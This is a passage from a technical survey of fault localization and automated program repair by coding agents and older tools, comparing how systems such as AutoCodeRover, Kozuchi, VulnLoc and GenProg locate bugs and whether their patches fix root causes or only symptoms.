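AutoCodeRover checks that each patch has the required format, applies to the original code and has no syntax problems such as bad indentation. If a patch fails, the agent tries again, up to three times. None of the checks that Zhang, Ruan and colleagues describe compares the edited code with the suspect locations. The record also contains plenty of other code that the agent could quote correctly and change, so the suspect locations guide the agent more than they restrict it.

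### Kozuchi: phases and guarded edits

*Kozuchi Agent* (Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Fujitsu system that combines features of staged pipelines and free agents. It divides the work into eight phases, in which the model reproduces the issue, writes a test for it, locates the code, finds existing tests that should keep passing, fixes the code, verifies the patch, closes the issue, and writes a report. The model chooses its own actions within each phase. When it finishes or gives up on a phase, software moves the run to the next phase or to a fallback phase.

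Each phase limits the tools and instructions given to the model. Kozuchi has three special tools. Line tracing records which lines run during the reproduction test and what values they handle. Caller tracing finds the paths through the program that lead to the suspect code. Guarded editing ties each edit to the line it is meant to change. Without a guard, an edit to "line 4" could overwrite the wrong statement if an earlier edit had shifted the lines.

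The guard prevents accidental misplacement, but it depends on the model's own expectation. If localization picks `parse_price()` but the model decides to patch `total()` and correctly identifies the line there, the edit matches its target and the guard allows it.

On Verified, 494 of Kozuchi's 495 patches applied cleanly. Bahrami and colleagues did not run the system without guarded editing or without the phases, so their results don't show how much either one contributes.

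### Can a pipeline recover from a wrong location?

A wrong location can be hard to undo. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that file selection limits every later stage, because none of them can inspect or edit an omitted file.

Agentless has this problem at each of its narrowing steps. It selected the right file for 245 of the 300 Lite issues, but its submitted patch edited the right file in only about 209. In at least 36 issues, the pipeline selected the right file but didn't edit it, either because it narrowed to the wrong place or because it wrote or chose a patch for somewhere else. The ten extra lines can bring in the right code when the chosen location is slightly off, and the four separate sets give the pipeline four chances to find it. After that, Agentless doesn't search for a new location, even if every candidate patch fails the test it wrote to reproduce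 the issue. Instead, it sets the test aside and submits a patch anyway. This is a sensible precaution against a faulty test, but the patches could also have failed because the location is wrong.

Agentless Mini gives the model whole files, so it can recover from a wrong guess about the function but not from a wrong choice of files. Sampling 160 patches per issue from the same files instead of 20 raised the resolve rate from 33.6% to 40.0%, but going up to 500 added only one more percentage point. Wei and colleagues list the separate stages among the limitations of their design, because the stages keep the model from learning from feedback and from considering the problem as a whole. They plan to let a later model learn its own strategy for finding and fixing the fault.

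AutoCodeRover can change direction during its search, but not after it passes the results to the patch-writing agent. When tests are available and a patch fails them, that agent tries again without a new search. It might pick different code from the search record, but it can't look up code that the search never retrieved. Rerunning the whole system starts a new search, and three runs together resolved more issues than one. However, each run started from scratch, so its search couldn't use information from earlier failed patches.

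Kozuchi is the only one of the four with explicit routes back to earlier phases. The model gave up on verifying the patch in 90 of 495 runs and on fixing the code in about five. It never gave up on localization or any other phase. Most of the rework was between fixing and verifying. Bahrami and colleagues don't say which phase follows a failed attempt at fixing, so some of those five runs, about 1% of the total, may have returned to localization.

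A route back to localization also needs something to trigger it. Suppose localization wrongly picks `total()` in the price program, and the repair model changes that function to skip `None`. The crash disappears and the test passes, so nothing triggers a new search, even in a pipeline that allows one. Recovery works best when a wrong location leads to an obviously bad patch, which a symptom patch often isn't.

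### What a location check leaves out

The symptom patch that makes `parse_price()` return 0 would pass all four pipelines' checks on the form of a patch. As a search-and-replace edit, it quotes existing text that occurs only once in the file, changes the line the model meant to change, and is valid Python. It also stays inside the located function, so it would pass even a strict software check on location. A pipeline would have to examine what the program computes to reject this edit.

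Of the 126 Verified issues that Kozuchi did not resolve, 115 had a patch that applied cleanly but did not make the failing tests pass. Six patches broke something else, and five issues had no usable record. The count of 115 doesn't show how many patches were in the wrong place and how many made the wrong change in the right place. *Loc2Repair* (Al Awad and Ivanov, 2026) raises the same objection to end-to-end results in general, because they combine poor file targeting and incorrect patches in a single score.

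Keeping patches small doesn't guarantee a fix either. Kozuchi resolved 81.7% of issues when its patch changed one to four lines, and 41.7% when it changed more than 100. But the link between patch size and success was no longer statistically significant after Bahrami and colleagues controlled for other factors, chiefly how difficult each issue was for other systems. Small patches probably succeed more often because easy issues need only small patches.

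Training can also reward a patch for being in the right place rather than for fixing the bug. Wei and colleagues rewarded their model for how closely the text of its patch matched the developers' patch, without running the code. They acknowledge that this may discourage fixes that work equally well but look different. In the price program, `return 0` would probably earn a higher reward than a correct fix in the loader, because it is among the same lines as the reference fix.

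## Does the located code hold the cause or only show the failure?

An edit constraint does the most harm when localization picks the place where the failure appears. In the price program, that place is `total()`, which crashes on `None`. Because the original text is available in `total()`, a repair model confined to that function still has one good option, which is to strip the comma before the call to `parse_price()`. If another function had parsed the prices earlier, `total()` would receive only a list containing 950 and `None`. No general rule in `total()` could then produce the right sum, because the function would have no record that the `None` had been "1,200". The model could skip the value, count it as zero or stop with a clearer error message, but the fault would remain.

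A patch at the crash site can only treat the symptom when the information needed for a real fix is no longer available there. *Localizing Vulnerabilities Statistically From One Exploit* (Shen, Kolluri and colleagues, 2021) describes a real case from LibTIFF, an image library. One function wrote past the end of a block of memory, and the program crashed later, in a shared utility function that releases memory. The utility function had no way to check whether the memory it received was intact, and changing it would have affected all the other code that used it. The developers added a size check before the write, where the size of the block was still available.

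But the crash site is sometimes the right place to patch. Shen and colleagues found a correct location for 38 vulnerabilities, and in 28 of them it was the crash site. For the other 10, they tried to write an equivalent patch at the crash site and could not. Most of the bugs they studied were buffer overflows, where the missing check often belongs next to the operation that crashes.

### Why localization drifts towards the failure

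Most of the evidence a localizer has comes from the failure end of the chain. Coverage scores measure how closely running a piece of code correlates with failing tests, which is why `total()` outranked `parse_price()` in the price program. The choice of tests can make this worse. When Shen and colleagues scored locations using tests from an older tool, F3, the top candidates were always at or next to the crash, because most of the tests F3 generates reach the crash.

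A stack trace lists the function calls that are still unfinished when the program crashes. In the price program, it would list `load_total()` and `total()` but not `parse_price()`, which has already returned its `None`. Real stack traces also often omit code that needs to change. In *Finding the Needle in the Crash Stack*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025) studied 454 crashes of SAP HANA, a commercial database with more than 35 million lines of code. On average, the stack trace included only 37% of the files that developers changed to fix the crash. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) cite a more favourable figure from earlier work, which found that about 60% of fixes changed a function on the crash stack.

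How much a trace reveals depends on the type of crash. When a program uses a null pointer, it usually crashes at once, and the top of the trace shows where. In SAP HANA, developers changed the first file in the trace when fixing 28% of these crashes. When a program stops itself because an internal check has failed, the trace mainly shows the code that stopped it. These failures made up almost two thirds of all the crashes, and developers changed the first file when fixing only 2% of them.

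Issue reports have a similar bias because they describe what a user did and saw, which is how the report for django-13964 led AutoCodeRover to a test file.

### How often do agents find the developers' lines?

A capable model could still reason from the failure back to the cause. *FaultLoc*, a 2026 benchmark, tests this on 900 real vulnerabilities from widely used open-source projects. The agent receives a bug report and an input that triggers the failure, and must identify the code responsible. Frontier agents reached only 40% overlap with the lines the developers changed in their patch, and they often chose the wrong file, an error that is now uncommon on SWE-bench.

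These scores are for locations only, so they don't show how often a wrong location leads to a symptom patch.

Results from OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, suggest that agents can pass strict tests without editing the same lines as the developers. In its benchmark, a patch must stop the failure for every known triggering input, including variants, and pass the project's functionality tests. Three coding agents succeeded in 82% to 86% of trials when they had to find the fault themselves, and in about 88% when they were given the code change that introduced the bug. The benchmark contains different bugs from *FaultLoc*, so the results are only loosely comparable, but a success rate above 80% here and a 40% overlap in *FaultLoc* suggest that many passing patches edit code the developers left alone. Some of these may be good fixes in another place, and others may be symptom patches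 that still passed the tests.

Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They had security researchers review 305 patches that targeted memory errors and similar vulnerabilities and had passed the automatic checks. The reviewers judged 57 of them to be symptom patches. The largest group of these, 20 patches, added a guard at the crash site.

Evidence of a failure is still much better than none. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) gives agents only a repository and the general type of weakness to look for, with no crash or bug report. The best system scored 0.229 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed files and false alarms. None of the models found a correct file for 38.4% of the 500 vulnerabilities.

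### Comparing runs that fail with runs that nearly fail

One way to trace a failure back is to generate many inputs close to the one that failed and see what separates those that fail from those that don't. Shen and colleagues built a tool called VulnLoc that does this from a single failing input. It records which way the program goes at each branch, such as an `if` statement, and gives each branch on the failing path two scores:

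```text
Necessity   = failing runs that take the branch / all failing runs
Sufficiency = failing runs that take the branch / all runs that take the branch
```

A branch with high necessity is a promising place to stop every failure. Normal runs seldom take a branch with high sufficiency, so a change there is less likely to disturb them. VulnLoc rescales both scores to a range of 0 to 1 and ranks branches by the square root of the sum of the squared scores.

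Suppose the tool tried ten variants of the price file, and only the four with a comma in a price crashed. Only those four would take the branch in `parse_price()` where the digit check fails, so that branch would have a necessity and a sufficiency of 1. All ten would enter the loop in `total()`, which would have a necessity of 1 but a sufficiency of only 0.4, so the branch would rank first.

The Ochiai formula is the geometric mean of the same two scores, so VulnLoc's main advance is its choice of tests. For each branch on the failing path, VulnLoc keeps the parts of the input that lead the program to that branch and changes the rest. Some of these runs take the branch and others don't, so the tool can compare them fairly at each branch. Tests that all reached the crash, or all failed, would give many branches the same score.

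For 38 of 43 vulnerabilities, VulnLoc's top five locations included one where a fix equivalent to the developers' would work. For 25 of them, the first location was correct. With tests from AFLGo, a tool that steers inputs towards a chosen point in the program (here the crash), the top five included a correct location for only 18 vulnerabilities.

These scores are correlations, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. In support of the method, they note that a failing run executes thousands of blocks of code, so five random guesses would almost never include the right one. They also found that the variables most closely linked to the failure near a top-ranked location were often the ones the developers' patch checked. But in 33 of the 43 vulnerabilities, the correct location did not have perfect scores on both measures. The method also depends on failing and normal runs taking different branches.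 If the fault is a wrong number in a line that every run executes, both kinds of run may take the same branches.

Even a true causal test wouldn't single out the fault. Such a test would change one thing in the program and check whether the failure disappears, but in the price program, changing either `parse_price()` or `total()` can stop the crash. To identify the fault, somebody still has to know what each function is supposed to do.

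### Combining several kinds of evidence

Wang and colleagues use related inputs in a newer repair system, Kumushi. It generates variants of the failing input for up to 12 hours and records the functions that run before each crash. It adds the functions on the crash stack and others connected to them through calls or shared data. Then it ranks all the candidates and gives the top 20 to a repair agent.

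The ranking rewards functions that show up in independent kinds of evidence. Kumushi first groups related clues, such as where the program allocated a block of memory and where it released it, so that one event doesn't count several times. It then combines the group scores:

```text
Score = 1 − (1 − score of group 1) × (1 − score of group 2) × ...
```

In an example from the paper, a function that appears only on the crash stack scores 0.85. Another function on the crash stack also has strong evidence from memory events, worth 0.95, so it scores 1 − 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.9925. A function can therefore outrank the crash site if the other evidence for it is strong enough.

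This method fails when no evidence connects the crash to the fault. In one bug in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, the compiler produced faulty instructions and the program crashed much later, when it ran them. Kumushi's analysis could not trace the crash back through those instructions, so it focused on the crash site. This led its agent to write a symptom patch, a check at the crash site that stopped the crash but left the compiler unchanged. OpenAI's Codex, which was free to choose its own steps, wrote a tool to display the compiled instructions, saw where they went wrong and fixed the compiler.

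### Letting a model follow the trail

*From Trace to Line* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) presents T2L, a system in which a language model interprets evidence from a crash. The Agentic Trace Analyzer collects this evidence by running the program with tools that detect memory errors and record the stack trace. A debugger adds the values of variables at the crash. The system also splits the source code into chunks that follow its structure, such as whole functions. The model uses the crash evidence to suggest suspicious lines, reads the code around them and revises its list. It can also pursue several explanations of the same crash in parallel, which helps when the most obvious one is wrong.

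Xi and colleagues tested T2L on 50 vulnerabilities. GPT-5 had the best result for finding the right chunk, at 58.0%, and Qwen3 Next 80B had the best for finding the exact lines in the developers' patch, at 54.8%. Pursuing several explanations raised GPT-5's line-level result from 41.7% to 52.0%.

These scores probably overstate how well T2L would do on a new bug. As Xi and colleagues describe it, the system checks its suggestions against the developers' patch between rounds, and an unfixed bug has no such patch. GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet both scored 0% without the Agentic Trace Analyzer, but removing it also removed the crash evidence. The result shows that the models needed that evidence, but it is a weaker test of how well they reasoned back from it.

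AutoCrashFL, which Kang and colleagues built for SAP HANA, has even less information to work with. A crash at a customer's site often leaves only a crash dump, a record of the program's state when it failed, and developers may have no input that reproduces the crash. The median dump in the study would take up about 3.1 million tokens, far more than GPT-4o, the model used, could read at once. AutoCrashFL therefore lets the model request the crash details and stack trace, view the code near a given line, and look up where the program defines a name. In each of ten runs per crash, the model lists one or more suspect files, and one vote is split equally among them. The vote totals across runs determine the final ranking.

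AutoCrashFL ranked a correct file first in 134 of the 454 crashes, or 30%. Taking files in the order of the stack trace ranked a correct file first in 11%, and putting files from unhandled errors first raised this to 17%. AutoCrashFL's advantage was largest when the program had stopped itself. It succeeded in 28% of those crashes, compared with 2% and 11% for the two simpler methods.

Most of the improvement came from choosing better among the files already in the stack trace. The tool for looking up definitions was meant to help the model find files outside the trace, but AutoCrashFL ranked a correct file first in 135 crashes without it, one more than with it. With the tool, it found a correct file that was missing from the trace in eight crashes, but didn't rank any of those files first. GPT-4o is an old model, and it often misused the tool, for example by asking about names that weren't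 on the line it specified. A newer model might find more of the files outside the trace.

### Is the developers' patch the right answer?

All of these results use the developers' patch as the reference, but a correct location can differ from the one the developers patched. In one bug in Libming, a library for Flash files, the program read a number from a file and later used it to look up a value in a table. The developers added a check right after the read, and VulnLoc suggested one just before the lookup. No code in between used or changed the number, so the two checks had the same effect.

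Of VulnLoc's 38 successes, 23 matched a location in the developers' patch. The other 15 were at different locations where Shen and colleagues could write an equivalent fix, which they tested on thousands of generated inputs. Counting only the 23 matches would have lowered the success rate from 88% to 53%.

*FaultLoc*'s 40% might not rise by a similar amount if it accepted equivalent fixes, because VulnLoc had five guesses per bug and was tested on different bugs. Equivalent locations also seem a better explanation for missed lines than for wrong files, since a check is usually easier to move within a function than to another file.

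The reference can also be wrong in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which developers' own patches were often incomplete or only treated the symptom. If the developers put a guard at the crash site, a system that chooses the crash site is scored as correct, and one that finds the fault is scored as wrong. For this reason, reviewers in the Kumushi study used the developers' patch only for guidance. They reproduced each crash and identified its cause before judging any patch. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a patch fixed the cause in 81% to 86% of cases, but such reviews take about 16 minutes per patch.

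Studies also count matches differently. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) uses two rules for patches with edits in several places. One requires a system to find every edited place, and the other requires it to find at least one. The paper also treats added code as a position in the file, because a patch that only inserts a missing check changes no existing line. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) requires an agent to edit every file that the developers edited but doesn't penalize it for editing others.

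| Study | What counts as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | The top-ranked file is any one of the files in the developers' fix | 30% |
| Xi and colleagues | The exact lines in the developers' patch | Up to 54.8% |
| Shen and colleagues | One of five locations is in the developers' patch or allows an equivalent fix | 88% |
| *Beyond Accuracy* | The agent edits all of the developers' files, and perhaps others | 40% to 75% |
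| *FaultLoc* | Overlap with the lines the developers changed | 40% |

Kang and colleagues' rule is especially lenient because the average fix in their study changed 4.37 files. A system could score a hit by naming a file that developers changed only to keep it compatible with the real fix.

*Beyond Accuracy* defends the developers' patch as a consistent and reproducible target. It acknowledges that equivalent patches may edit different files, but argues that every agent faces the same test. This is a reasonable argument for comparing systems, particularly when they differ widely. Codex edited all of the developers' files for 75% of bugs and Qwen Code for 40%, and alternative fixes are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. The argument is weaker for small differences, because the errors may not affect all systems equally. A system that tends to fix problems early in the chain would score lower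 whenever developers added a guard later on, while a model that has memorized the developers' patch would score higher. Consistency also doesn't make 40% or 75% a reliable estimate of how often an agent finds the cause.

Researchers can avoid relying on developers by inserting the faults themselves. In *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) added simple one-line faults to 1,307 Python and Java programs, then asked ten language models to find the faulty line from the code and a description of what the program should do. When a model succeeded, the researchers changed the program without affecting its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or adding misleading comments or unused code. The models then failed to find the same fault in 78% of cases. They also did much better near the top of a program. Of the faults they found,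 56% were in the first quarter of the lines and 6% were in the last quarter. Much of their success apparently depended on how the code looked. The models in this test could not run the program or search for evidence as an agent can, and newer models may be less easily misled.

The opposite check is to remove the fault and see whether a system still reports one. A system that had identified the cause should then report nothing. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* includes repositories that developers have already patched. Some systems that were good at finding vulnerable files still reported unsupported locations in these repositories.

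## When the location is right, does the patch remove the cause?

Many patches are possible even at the correct location, and a pipeline that accepts any patch that passes the tests can easily submit a bad one. Researchers ran into this problem with GenProg, a repair tool for C programs, years before language models wrote patches.

### GenProg: deleting the code that fails

GenProg decides where to edit with a simple form of SBFL. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, gave each statement a weight according to the tests that run it:

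```text
1.0   only failing tests run the statement
0.1   both failing and passing tests run it
0     no test runs it
```

GenProg picks a statement at random, with higher-weighted statements more likely to be chosen. It then deletes the statement, inserts another before it, or replaces it, each with equal probability. Any new code must come from elsewhere in the same program, because the researchers expected a program to already contain much of the code needed to repair it. GenProg combines and alters candidate patches over many rounds, favouring those that pass more tests, until one passes every test or time runs out. In 2012 the researchers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 defects in eight open-source programs, at an average cost of $7.32 per repair.

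A version of GenProg for Python could not write the correct fix for the price program, because no statement in the program removes commas. Given the ten tests from the SBFL example, it would assign a weight of 1.0 to the line `return None` in `parse_price()`. Deleting that line changes nothing, because a Python function that ends without returning a value returns `None` anyway. The line in `total()` that adds each price gets a weight of only 0.1, but deleting it stops the crash. Every file then adds up to 0, and all ten tests pass as long as none checks a sum.

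In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) found a similar problem in real programs when they re-examined the published patches for 55 defects. For 37 of the defects, none of the patches gave the right outputs even on the test suite's own inputs. Some of the test scripts had ignored the program's output and checked only whether it exited with code 0, which signals that it ended without an error.

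That left 18 defects with a plausible patch, and GenProg produced a correct patch for only two of them. It usually produced several patches per defect, and 104 of its 110 plausible patches were equivalent to a single deletion. These removed a line or block of code, or inserted a `return` or `exit` that skipped it. Some of the patches Qi and colleagues examined, from GenProg and two related tools, removed features that users would want or introduced security vulnerabilities.

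Poor localization doesn't fully explain these results. GenProg appears to have required a developer to name the source file to patch, so it began with the right file. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a tool that only removes functionality and doesn't need that hint. Kali found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, slightly better than GenProg on both measures. Its patches were often at exactly the lines that needed to change, even when deleting code there was wrong. The researchers therefore recommended using the patches as clues for a developer rather than as fixes.

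Deleting code is occasionally the correct fix. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) gives an example from PHP's function for comparing parts of two strings, where Kali disabled an `if` statement that the developers' own fix also removed.

Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches. When Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that caught the wrong patches and reran GenProg on those defects, it produced no patches. One likely reason is that GenProg could not express the correct fixes. A later tool, SPR, could in principle write a correct patch for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could have produced only three of those patches. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) suggests that GenProg would never be able to fix the rest.

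A language model can write almost any code, so this limit matters much less today. But a model can also write a much greater variety of symptom patches, and those will pass a weak test too.

### AutoCodeRover: the right methods and the wrong change

The researchers who built AutoCodeRover checked it for the same problem. At least two of them compared each plausible patch on SWE-bench Lite with the patch from the project's developers, and they counted it as correct only if it had the same effect. Over three runs, AutoCodeRover produced plausible patches for 78 issues, and the researchers found a correct one for 51 of them (65.4%). The other 27 issues had only overfitting patches, which were plausible but incorrect. All but two of the overfitting patches changed the same methods as the developers' patches.

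In another 88 issues, 29.3% of the 300 in the benchmark, AutoCodeRover changed every method that the developers had changed, but its patch failed the tests. This was the largest group of failures. If the 51 correct patches were also in the developers' methods, adding these 88 issues to those with plausible patches gives about 164 in which AutoCodeRover edited the right methods. It wrote a correct patch in roughly 31% of them. The rate would be higher for current models, since this experiment used GPT-4 from early 2024.

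Zhang and Fan attribute most of the overfitting to the limits of the model or to missing context. They also found two causes in the issue text. Sometimes the person reporting the bug suggested a patch, and the model followed the suggestion although the developers later chose a different fix. Other reports mentioned one case that needed handling, and the model fixed only that case, while the developers also fixed similar cases the report left out.

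Suppose someone reports that the price program crashes on "1,200". A developer might find that "$950" and "1 200" also crash it, and handle all three formats in `parse_price()`. A model that reads the report literally might handle only commas. Its patch is in the right function and removes part of the cause, so it is an incomplete fix rather than a symptom patch. Zhang and Fan don't report how many overfitting patches were incomplete fixes like this one and how many only hid a failure. Telling the model to stay in `parse_price()` would not have prevented either kind of patch.

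### What does the exact location add?

In their study of localization context, Sepidband and colleagues eliminated localization errors by copying the correct locations from the developers' patches. They varied how much of this information GPT-5-mini received, testing 61 settings on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per issue in each setting.

Whenever the model received a file, it received the full text. The prompt listed any functions and lines as confirmed places to edit, with an instruction to prioritize them, but this list did not limit the code the model received.

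| What the model received with the issue | Issues resolved | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| No code | 18 | 3.6% |
| The files the developers changed | 281 | 56.2% |
| Those files and the exact lines | 282 | 56.4% |
| Those files and the functions | 295 | 59.0% |
| Those files, the functions and the exact lines | 299 | 59.8% |
| Those files and related files | 303 | 60.6% |
| Those files, related files, the functions, related functions and the exact lines | 317 | 63.4% |

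The jump from 3.6% to 56.2% mostly reflects the difference between seeing code and seeing none, so it is weaker evidence for localization than it looks. A model with no code must guess or remember the existing lines well enough for its edit to apply, and the 18 successes without code probably came from familiarity with these popular projects. Sepidband and colleagues describe the choice of files as the dominant factor, but none of the 61 settings isolates its effect. That would have required a setting with only wrong files, or one that included the right files without pointing them out.

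The rows with exact lines are a better test, because the model already has the code and only the precision of the location changes. Giving the model the exact lines as well as the right files resolved one more issue out of 500. Across the study's 12 pairs of settings that differ only in whether the exact lines are given, the effect ranged from 12 fewer issues resolved to nine more, averaging zero. With only one attempt per issue, much of this variation could be chance, but there is no sign that pointing to the right line reliably helps.

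Showing the repair model more surrounding code helped more than giving it a more precise location. The ten best settings all included related files chosen by a language model. On average, these settings showed the repair model 8.5 files, compared with 1.25 when it saw only the files that the developers changed. Sepidband and colleagues suggest that the extra code shows how the faulty part fits into the system and provides similar code to copy. The 63.4% figure is optimistic because the model that chose the related files was given the files, functions and lines that the developers had changed, which no pipeline would have for a new bug.

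Even in the best setting, 183 issues remained unresolved, compared with 201 when the model had only the developers' exact files, functions and lines. A stronger model would resolve some of these, and some may have unfair tests. But for this model, a perfect location was not enough in at least a third of issues.

Patches to the same location can differ in what they do. SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, ignored the extra coordinate when computing the distance between a two-dimensional point and a three-dimensional one, so the distance from (2, 0) to (1, 0, 2) came out as 1 instead of √5. In two of the settings, GPT-5-mini edited the same lines of the same function. With only the faulty function marked, its patch treated the missing coordinate as zero and gave the right answer. With related geometry functions marked as well, its patch treated the comparison as a mistake and raised an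 error. Both patches remove the wrong number, and a check on location could not distinguish them.

For another SymPy bug, the model wrote a patch much like GenProg's. SymPy crashed when computing the determinants of some matrices because a simplification step failed on an invalid value. Given only the file that the developers changed, the model deleted the call to that step. This stopped the crash, but SymPy needs the step for other matrices. When the model also saw related files, it kept the call, guarded it against the failing case and used the result.

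But more context doesn't always lead towards the cause. In a third case, SymPy crashed while looking for a common divisor of two expressions that its search couldn't handle. When simple rules chose the related files, the model's patch caught the error at that point and used 1 as the divisor. When a language model chose the files, the patch instead changed how a general-purpose part of the library reports errors, a change that Sepidband and colleagues call a symptom fix.

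The successful patch catches an exception, which is often a sign of a symptom patch. Here it is legitimate because 1 divides everything, so the program still gets the right result and only misses a chance to simplify it. A reader has to know what the code is supposed to compute to tell this patch from a symptom patch.

The percentages in the table are resolve rates, which count a symptom patch as a success if it passes the tests, so they don't measure how often patches fix the root cause.

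### Twelve simple tasks that every agent failed

In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) collected 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and found 55 tasks that no agent had solved. Most needed large patches, but for 12 the developers had changed no more than ten lines in a single file. The benchmark's human annotators had estimated that each of these 12 would take less than an hour, and four of them less than 15 minutes.

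For each task, the researchers then compared the developers' patch with the one from the agent that did best on that task. These agents had found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in ten. The researchers attribute ten of the failures to poor judgement about the architecture, meaning that the agent changed the wrong layer of the program or gave its fix the wrong scope. In the other two, one agent wrote a correct fix and then abandoned it, and the other didn't know the right commands for formatting mathematics.

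Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that agents patch symptoms rather than root causes. This fits some of the ten tasks better than others. In one, the agent changed a function's caller when the fault was in the function itself. In another, it changed the code that uses a value when the fault was in the code that produces it. But the researchers describe a third simply as wrong control flow. In a fourth, the agent followed the fix suggested in the issue while the developers redesigned the code, one of the causes Zhang and Fan had noticed two years earlier. These last two patches are wrong, but they don't necessarily hide a failure and leave its cause in place.

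The task examined most closely, matplotlib-23476, is a clear case of choosing the wrong layer. Matplotlib, a plotting library, stores each figure's resolution in dots per inch (DPI). On a high-resolution screen, such as that of an M1 Mac, it doubles the DPI for display and keeps the original in a separate attribute. The bug appears when a program pickles a figure, which is Python's way of saving an object to load later. The method that prepares the figure for saving, `__getstate__()`, includes the doubled DPI. Matplotlib doubles it again after each load, so a 200 DPI figure goes to 400, then 800, and so on.

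The developers' fix takes three lines and puts the original number into the saved copy. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```python
def __getstate__(self):
    state = copy_of_figure_data(self)
    state["_dpi"] = state["_original_dpi"]   # the fix
    return state
```

The best agent took 61 steps. It found `figure.py`, which contains this method, and understood that the number was doubling. It then tried to prevent the doubling by editing four files in the part of Matplotlib that draws figures on the screen. But that code doubles the number deliberately, because high-resolution screens need it. The bug is that Matplotlib saves a number meant only for the current screen.

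A staged pipeline would have blocked the agent's patch if localization had picked `figure.py` and a strict edit constraint had rejected changes to any other file. The repair model would then have had to find a fix closer to the right one. It could still have written a symptom patch in `figure.py`, for instance by halving the DPI of every figure after loading. That would work on this Mac, but a figure saved on an ordinary screen would load at half its resolution.

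Limiting the patch to `__getstate__()` would probably have helped more. The method mainly determines what goes into the saved copy, so a patch there would naturally change which DPI value is saved. The model could still write a bad patch, such as one that omits the DPI and loses the user's setting, but the good patch is much easier to see.

Localization would first have to choose `__getstate__()`, which requires recognizing that the fault is in saving the number and not in doubling it. The agent got this wrong even though it had already read the right file. A localizer that made the same mistake would have returned the four display files, and an edit constraint would then have ruled out the correct fix. In this task, choosing the right function is most of the work of diagnosing the bug, and the patch is easy to write after that.

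The case is also unusual among the 12 because the agent did not edit the right file. Agents edited the right file in ten of the 12 tasks, so at least eight of the ten architectural mistakes involved a patch that changed the right file. Restricting agents to that file might have prevented some unnecessary edits elsewhere, but they could still have made the same mistakes inside it. Restricting them to the right function might have helped with some of these, but the researchers report only how often agents edited the right file. A different agent framework is not an obvious remedy either, since the same study found that frameworks matter less as models improve.

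Twelve tasks are too few to show how common such mistakes are, especially since the researchers chose them because every agent had failed. Unsolved tasks are also the most likely to have unfair tests, as OpenAI found when it audited difficult Verified tasks. Mehtiyev and Assunção judged each patch against the developers', so a legitimate fix in another layer would look like an architectural mistake. They also examined only the best agent's patch for each task. Still, these cases are useful because the patches are short and the agents almost always reached the right file, so neither the size of the fix nor the search for the file can explain the failures.

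### Correct code that agents later overwrote

A much larger study, *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that agents often fail even when they edit the right code. It analysed 16,758 runs by three agents with seven models and sorted each failed run by how far the agent got. The agent either never opened the right files, opened them without reading the right functions, read those functions but edited something else, or edited the right functions and still failed.

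On SWE-bench Verified, the five more capable models edited the right functions in 60% to 69% of their failed runs with two of the agents, SWE-Agent and OpenHands. GPT-5 in SWE-Agent did so in 68% of its failed runs and missed the right files in only 7%.

These percentages are somewhat generous because a run counts as editing the right functions if it edits at least half of the ones the developers changed, even if it misses the rest. The researchers looked more closely at 914 such failures from SWE-Agent and classed 17.6% as edits to the wrong function in the right file. The pattern is also weaker on PolyBench Verified, a benchmark of issues in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript, where GPT-5 edited the right functions in only 31% of failed runs and more often failed to read them. Localization is still a serious obstacle outside the well-known Python projects of SWE-bench.

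The researchers sorted the 914 failures into five groups by comparing the text of the agent's edits with the developers' patch.

| What went wrong | Share of the 914 failures |
|---|---|
| Coherence Collapse: the agent lost or kept replacing its own edits | 39.7% |
| Wrong logic in the right place | 33.0% |
| Wrong function in the right file | 17.6% |
| Incomplete fix or missing edge case | 7.9% |
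| No edit, although the agent appeared to understand the bug | 1.8% |

Coherence Collapse takes two forms. In 266 runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits survived in the final patch. In another 97, one of the agent's edits shared more than half of the text of the developers' patch, but the agent later overwrote or damaged that edit. Five of these edits were identical to the developers' patch, and all five passed when Kim and colleagues recovered them and submitted them to the benchmark.

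This is a different problem from writing a symptom patch, because the agent finds the right place and writes the developers' fix but doesn't recognize that it should stop. Saving a copy whenever the code passes the available tests would protect such a fix, but it would equally protect any symptom patch that passes those tests.

Some of the wrong-logic cases are probably symptom patches, but the method can't identify them because it compares only the text of patches. The study also sorts only failed runs, so it would miss any symptom patch that passed the tests.

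One of their experiments does measure how much confirming the right location helps a free agent. Each time GPT-5 opened a file that the developers had changed, a message confirmed that the file was relevant. This raised its resolve rate on Verified from 66.0% to 70.6%. The gain was larger than chance would explain, but nearly 30% of issues remained unresolved even though the agent almost always received the message.

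### Testing patches on new triggering inputs

To find symptom patches among the successes, researchers need stricter tests than SWE-bench provides. CRSBench, the OpenSSF benchmark mentioned earlier, partly meets this need by running each patch on variants of the triggering input as well as on functionality tests. It includes real bugs and bugs that researchers inserted by hand, in C, C++ and Java projects (OSS-CRS, *CRSBench*).

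In the benchmark's delta mode, but not in its full mode, the agent receives the commit (the recorded code change) that introduced the bug. The AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition for systems that find and patch vulnerabilities on their own, uses the same two modes. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that in the competition's delta mode, the vulnerability must appear only after the commit is applied, so the commit is closely tied to the cause.

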